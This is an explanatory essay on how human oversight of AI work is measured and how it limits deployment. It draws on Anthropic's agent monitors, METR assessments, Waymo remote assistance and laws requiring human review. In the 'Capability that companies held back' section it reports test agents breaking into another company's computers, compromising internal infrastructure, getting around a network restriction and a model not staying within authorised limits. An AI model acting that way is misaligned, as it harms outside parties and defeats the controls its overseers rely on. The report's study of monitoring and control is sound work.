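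People already check little of what AI agents do at Anthropic. About 30,000 agents work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about 1 in 47,000 of the decisions Anthropic analysed in August. Another automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person. If each of those 50 took an hour to read, people would spend about one hour on this check for every 100,000 hours of agent work.

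That is a tiny v, but these checks look for dangerous behaviour and do not replace the researcher who decides whether an experiment was sound. Their detection rate is also unknown, so a block rate of 1 action in 47,000 could mean that the agents very rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of the bad actions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website. Since Anthropic's engineers had already missed those bugs, the estimate suggests that AI and human reviewers miss partly different errors. It does not show how many bugs people would catch that Claude misses.

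Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, review has already become the bottleneck, and Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's Law.

The measured gains at Anthropic are smaller when the measure is closer to the final result. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the true gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI made them about four times as productive. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents at least doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

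METR has since examined Anthropic from outside and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI, used mainly to assist researchers who remain in control. It did not find significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

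Human review may slow research at Anthropic without stopping it from accelerating. Progress also depends on computing power and on how hard new ideas are to find, so the gap between eight times as much code and 1.9 times as much progress doesn't measure how much review slows research.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

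### Capability that companies held back

In 2026, leading developers also stopped using some of their systems because they did not trust how those systems behaved. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. The company shut down part of its training system and brought it back with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.

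Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around a network restriction during training, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

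GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of supervision limiting deployment, because OpenAI had a capable model and a release date but did not trust the model's behaviour. Reviewing finished work does little to protect against such a system. A reviewer can stop a bad letter before the claims firm sends it, but an agent that breaks into another company's computers has done the damage before anyone reads its report. Each action has to be checked before the agent takes it, and requiring a person to approve every one would remove most of the time saved.

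The halts may have disrupted work less than they seem to have. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted where staff could run it. Over the following week, Astra-class models' use of computing power fell by 59 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Other models' use rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power before the restrictions, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent.

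OpenAI's researchers therefore found other uses for the computing power, although those may have been less valuable. The restriction was a response to what Astra could do as well as how it behaved, so the burden of oversight alone does not explain it.

The Indian Express lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released by early November. Staff were using unreleased models, and those with access to the most capable one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The delay may reflect caution or ordinary commercial timing.

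Some of the caution concerned research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show how small the human part of a supervised task can become. Waymo, the largest American operator, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles. It was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week at the time. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. If a human driver would spend 30 minutes on each ride, including the drive to the passenger, v is about 1.8/30, or 0.06.

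The assistants spend part of that time waiting for requests, so they spend even less time helping. But the calculation leaves out the people who clean and charge the cars or go out to stranded ones. A driver would do some of that work too.

Waymo needs so few assistants because they do not watch every journey. The car requests help when its software cannot resolve a situation, and it keeps driving itself while an assistant responds. This works only if the car detects that it needs help, so it would not protect against a system that was confidently wrong or that concealed a fault.

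Rare errors can also cost far more than the remote assistants do. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Cruise had reported that remote staff helped its cars only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, so a low v did not mean that the public or regulators would tolerate the remaining errors.

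### Laws that require a person

Some laws keep people involved even when AI is reliable. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A California law in force since 2025 allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny a health insurance claim as medically unnecessary.

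The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and education. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to do so. The Act does not generally require someone to check every result. But for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

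These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They therefore cannot explain much of what firms have done so far, except where firms prepared early.

At the claims firm, a legal duty to check would matter most once the AI became very reliable. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the duty would add about $26 to the cost of each letter. At 5 per cent, it would add nothing, because the firm would choose to check anyway.

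A law can more easily require someone to approve a decision than ensure that they read the file first. At He and colleagues' company, human reviewers approved half of the pull requests without comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but a rule that required only approval would treat careful and careless reviewers the same. Such a rule might keep v low while doing little to catch errors.

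### Why firms say they hold back

Surveys of firms suggest that most of those without AI go without it mainly for lack of need, not distrust. In the Census Bureau survey of American businesses used in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney and colleagues, 2024), the most common reason for not adopting AI was that it did not apply to the business. That answer is hard to interpret. A manager may give it because the firm has no suitable work, because she has never looked into AI, or because she assumes that checking it would take too long.

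Firms that use AI differ greatly in how much of its output they check. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 27 per cent of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed everything it produced before use. A similar share said they reviewed 20 per cent or less. The two groups may use AI for different kinds of work, since a bad internal summary does less harm than a bad contract. If they use it for the same kind of work, at least one group is probably checking the wrong amount.

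Financial firms seem to keep people involved more consistently. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that about 55 per cent of AI uses in British finance involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The survey does not show whether firms kept people involved because of regulation, distrust or the limits of the technology.

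These surveys predate the agents that software developers were using in 2026, so the share of firms with no use for AI may since have fallen. If it has, trust in AI and the effort of checking its work could now matter more. A better survey would record, for particular tasks, whether the firm had tried AI, what the AI cost, how long people spent checking its work, and why the firm stopped using it, if it did.

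### Separating cause from choice

The effect of oversight is hard to isolate because firms choose both what to automate and how much to check. They tend to check most where errors are expensive, so comparing closely checked work with lightly checked work would mix the effect of checking with the effect of higher stakes. Skilled people may also use AI differently. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better. If these people also need less time to check the results, a firm with many experts would automate more than other firms with the same AI and rules.

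Most records also leave out tasks that firms considered automating but left to people. If checking made AI too expensive for a task, there is no AI output to review and there are no errors to count. Records of AI in use can therefore understate the cost of oversight, because they mainly cover tasks where that cost was low enough for firms to use AI.

To measure the effect, economists would need the cost of checking to change for reasons unrelated to the work. The EU's deadlines could provide such a change if they hold, because the legal definition of high risk will cover some systems and exclude similar ones. A software company could learn more quickly by choosing at random which low-risk changes need a human reviewer, then comparing output and defects a year later.
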